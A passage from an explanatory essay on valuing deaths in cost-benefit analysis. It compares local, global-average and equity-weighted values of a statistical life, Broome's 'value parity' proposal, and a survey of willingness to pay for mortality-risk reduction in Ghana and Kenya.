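In economic theory, ε and η need not be equal. In the simplest model, a person who faces a small risk of death compares losing all their future well-being with giving up a little income, so the VSL equals their well-being divided by the marginal utility of their income. Equity weights are proportional to marginal utility, so multiplying the VSL by an equity weight cancels the marginal utility and leaves a value proportional to well-being. A utilitarian would then weight a death by the well-being the person would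 otherwise have had.

Ferranna and colleagues use a utility function with η = 1 and subsistence at $1 a day, under which a year of life in A contains 2.4 times as much well-being as a year in C. If the two people who die would otherwise have lived equally long, the death in A counts 2.4 times as much as the death in C, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.3. A prioritarian with γ = 1 divides by each person's level of well-being, so all deaths count equally again. Maximin would give no weight to deaths in A or B as long as people in C are worse off.

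These cases fit what Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce found in their 1997 paper, which set out the general formula for equity weights. Uniform values are consistent with a wide range of reasonable welfare functions, but some defensible functions imply unequal values. The critics of the IPCC chapter were therefore wrong that fairness always requires a uniform value, and its defenders cannot dismiss a uniform value as merely political.

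### Counting the same 31,000 deaths

Suppose a heatwave kills 1,000 people in A, 10,000 in B and 20,000 in C. With ε = 1, the local VSLs are $9 million, $2.25 million and $450,000, and the average over the whole population is $2.22 million.

| Method | Deaths in A (billions) | Deaths in B (billions) | Deaths in C (billions) | Total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local values, unweighted | $9 | $22.5 | $9 | $40.5 |
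| One global average value | $2.2 | $22.2 | $44.4 | $68.8 |
| Equity weights, η = 1 | $9 | $90 | $180 | $279 |
| Equity weights, η = 1.4 | $9 | $157 | $597 | $762 |

The two middle rows both count every death equally and differ only in the reference income. The VSL is $2.22 million for someone with the world average income and $9 million for someone in A. The choice between an average and a rich-country value, which divided the IPCC's authors from their critics, therefore matters only if the analyst leaves the costs unweighted.

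The EPA uses local values for deaths around the world, so one Swiss life counts about the same as 20 Bangladeshi lives. The agency says these numbers describe what average residents would pay, not how much it values people. Broome replies that by adding the numbers up to guide American decisions, the agency treats them as measures of how much good it does to save each life.

Suppose one threat will kill a random member of a group of identical people, and another will kill a particular member. Removing either prevents exactly one death, so expected utility theory values both removals equally. It therefore does not help to say that a VSL prices a risk rather than a life. Fairness may favour rescuing the particular person, as in Diamond's objection to Harsanyi, but Broome treats fairness as a separate consideration.

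The EPA justifies adding unweighted values with the Kaldor-Hicks test. Broome considers the test discredited, and gives two arguments against it besides the reversals Scitovsky described. In the first, the rich Dives would pay more than enough to compensate the poor Lazarus for having his hovel moved out of Dives's view. Moving the hovel without paying Lazarus passes the test, although Dives gains only a slightly better view and Lazarus loses a decent place to live. The second argument comes from Terence Gorman, who showed in 1955 that Scitovsky's repair, which also requires that the reverse change fail the test, can still rank three situations in a circle. Defenders of the test can say that such circles are rare, but that doesn't answer the first argument, which involves no circle.

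The EPA is also inconsistent by its own standard, because it gives every American the same VSL whatever their income. Bressler and Heal (2022) point out in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change* that the Kaldor-Hicks test does not permit this. The 2023 guidance on weights instructed agencies not to weight these equal values again, because they already contain an implicit weight.

The simplest alternative is to use one value of a life for all countries. The IPCC's third assessment recommended this in 2001, and the IPCC's *The Use of Average Damages* describes it as a special case of weighting by income. Broome objects that it distorts the choices poor people would make for themselves. If an analyst raises the value of a life in C from $450,000 to $2.22 million but not the value of schools and harvests, the analysis will favour saving lives over things that people in C want more.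 Equity weights avoid this because they raise the value of everything in C by the same factor.

If VSLs are proportional to income, as the EPA assumes, weights with η = 1 and American income as the reference give every death the American value. Under these assumptions, Prest and colleagues found that weighting multiplies the social cost of carbon by about four. That multiple also reflects weights on crops, energy and other losses, so valuing deaths equally would raise the social cost of carbon by less on its own.

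### Broome's proposal

Broome would derive the weights from a good that benefits everyone equally, and he settles on a healthy year of life as an acceptable approximation. He rejects a whole life because a longer life is better than a shorter one, and a year of life because good health makes a year better. Analysts would choose each country's weight so that a healthy year has the same weighted value everywhere, then apply that weight to all other goods in the country.

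In practice, an analyst would first divide a reliable VSL by the number of healthy years an average person has left, discounted at the rate people apply to their own future. Broome reports estimates of 6% or 8% a year for this rate. Someone in A with forty healthy years ahead has about 15 after discounting at 6%, so a VSL of $9 million implies $600,000 per healthy year. The analyst then uses an income elasticity to scale this figure to other countries. Broome thinks 1.4 is reasonable, which gives about $9,050 for a healthy year in C. For a healthy year to have the same value in both countries, a dollar in C must count as 66 dollars in A. Broome calls these conversion rates "value parity" exchange rates.

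This is an equity weight with η = 1.4, as in the 2023 American guidance, but Broome derives it without asking anyone about inequality. If a healthy year is equally good for everyone, then differences in what people would pay for one show how much a dollar is worth to them. On this view the elasticity of the value of a healthy year and η are the same number, so the weighting necessarily gives equal losses of healthy life equal values. The heatwave would cost $279 billion if all its victims lost the same number of healthy years.

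The proposal therefore depends on that one assumption. Broome admits that a healthy year is probably better on average for a rich person, since life tends to go better for the rich in other ways. But surveys find that happiness rises far less than proportionally with income, so this difference could justify only a small part of the gap in the EPA's values.

Fleurbaey and Hammitt object that counting healthy years disadvantages people with short life expectancy. Broome answers that it is unfair that people in some countries die young, but that the valuation itself is not unfair. Fairness calls for extra redistribution to these people, beyond what the weighted analysis recommends. Someone who doubts that this redistribution will happen has a reason to use prioritarian weights instead.

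### Safety that poor people pay for themselves

The case for local values is strongest when poor people pay for the project themselves. Suppose the government of C could prevent one death among 100,000 people by charging each of them $10 for cleaner water. At a VSL of $450,000, the lower risk is worth $4.50 to each person, so all of them would rather keep the money. An analyst who used the global average of $2.22 million would recommend the project, which would leave them all worse off by their own judgment. Sunstein makes the same point when he argues against forcing poor people to buy expensive safe cars.

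Equity weights do not cause this mistake if the analyst also weights the costs. At η = 1, with A's income as the reference, the death counts as $9 million but the $1 million charge counts as $20 million, so the project fails. When the same people pay and benefit, the weights cancel, and the result is the same as with unweighted local values.

The argument no longer applies when somebody else causes the harm and pays to reduce it. If A's emissions endanger people in C, and A's taxpayers would pay to cut those emissions, nobody in C gives up food or schooling for the extra safety. What A owes people in C doesn't depend on what they could afford to pay, just as what someone owes for breaking a neighbour's window doesn't depend on what the neighbour would have paid to protect it. With the weights, A should be prepared to spend up to $9 million to prevent a death in C.

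Local values still matter in choosing what form the help should take. If A has set aside $1 million for these 100,000 people and could give each of them $10 in cash, they would prefer the cash to safety they value at $4.50. Governments almost never offer cash in place of emission cuts, but foreign aid donors and charities do face a choice between cash and other kinds of help.

### Asking the people who receive aid

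GiveWell, a non-profit that recommends charities, has to compare programmes that save lives with programmes that raise incomes. To help it do so, Redfern and colleagues surveyed 1,820 people in poor households in Ghana and Kenya in 2019. Interviewers used pictures to teach respondents about probability, then described a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years. They asked how much respondents would pay, in small instalments, for a product that reduced this risk by 5 or 10 in 1,000.

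Respondents who showed sufficient understanding would pay an average of $393 for the smaller reduction in mortality risk. Dividing by the reduction of 0.005 gives a VSL of about $78,600, more than five times the $14,000 obtained by transferring the American VSL with an income elasticity of 1.5. An elasticity of about 1.1 would make the transferred value match the survey.

The choice of a value of a statistical life (VSL) can reverse a decision about aid. Suppose a charity could prevent an adult's death for $20,000 or hand out the same sum in cash. At a VSL of $14,000, recipients would prefer the cash. At $78,600, the programme is worth almost four times as much to them as the cash. Redfern and colleagues conclude that the usual ways of transferring VSLs from rich countries may undervalue health programmes in poor ones, and report similar results from surveys in Tanzania and Burkina Faso.

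The figure is uncertain, however. The researchers excluded the 37% of respondents who failed at least one test of understanding, and many people could not tell a risk of 10 in 1,000 from one of 10 in 10,000. People first offered the larger reduction would pay $668 for it, while people first offered the smaller one would pay $452, although the larger one prevents twice as many deaths. The VSL is therefore about $67,000 or $90,000, depending on which offer came first.

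The researchers also asked respondents to choose, for their community, between saving children's lives and giving cash to poor households. Most people found this easier than thinking about small risks. On average, they valued saving one child under five as much as about 91 cash transfers of $1,000, but the estimate was 14.5 in Kenya and 201 in Ghana, with very wide margins of error in both. In Ghana, more than half of the respondents chose to save lives however much cash the interviewers offered, partly because some doubted that the money would be shared out or spent properly.

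Age mattered much more when respondents chose for their community than when they chose for their own families. They would pay only 1.2 times as much to protect their own child under five as to protect themselves, but for the community, they valued saving a child under five about nine times as highly as saving an adult aged 19 to 40. The calculation gave a negative value for people over 40, which Redfern and colleagues interpreted as a strong preference for saving the young, not as a wish to see older people die. A VSL measures what people would give up for their own safety, so it cannot capture their views about whose lives should be saved first. GiveWell received a model that let its staff choose how much weight to give each method and earlier studies.

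The survey also bears on Broome's weights. If the elasticity between rich and poor countries is 1.1 instead of 1.4, a dollar in C should count as about 27 dollars in A, not 66. On Broome's reasoning, if people in the poorest countries would pay a larger share of their income for safety than economists had assumed, an extra dollar also matters less to them than economists had assumed.
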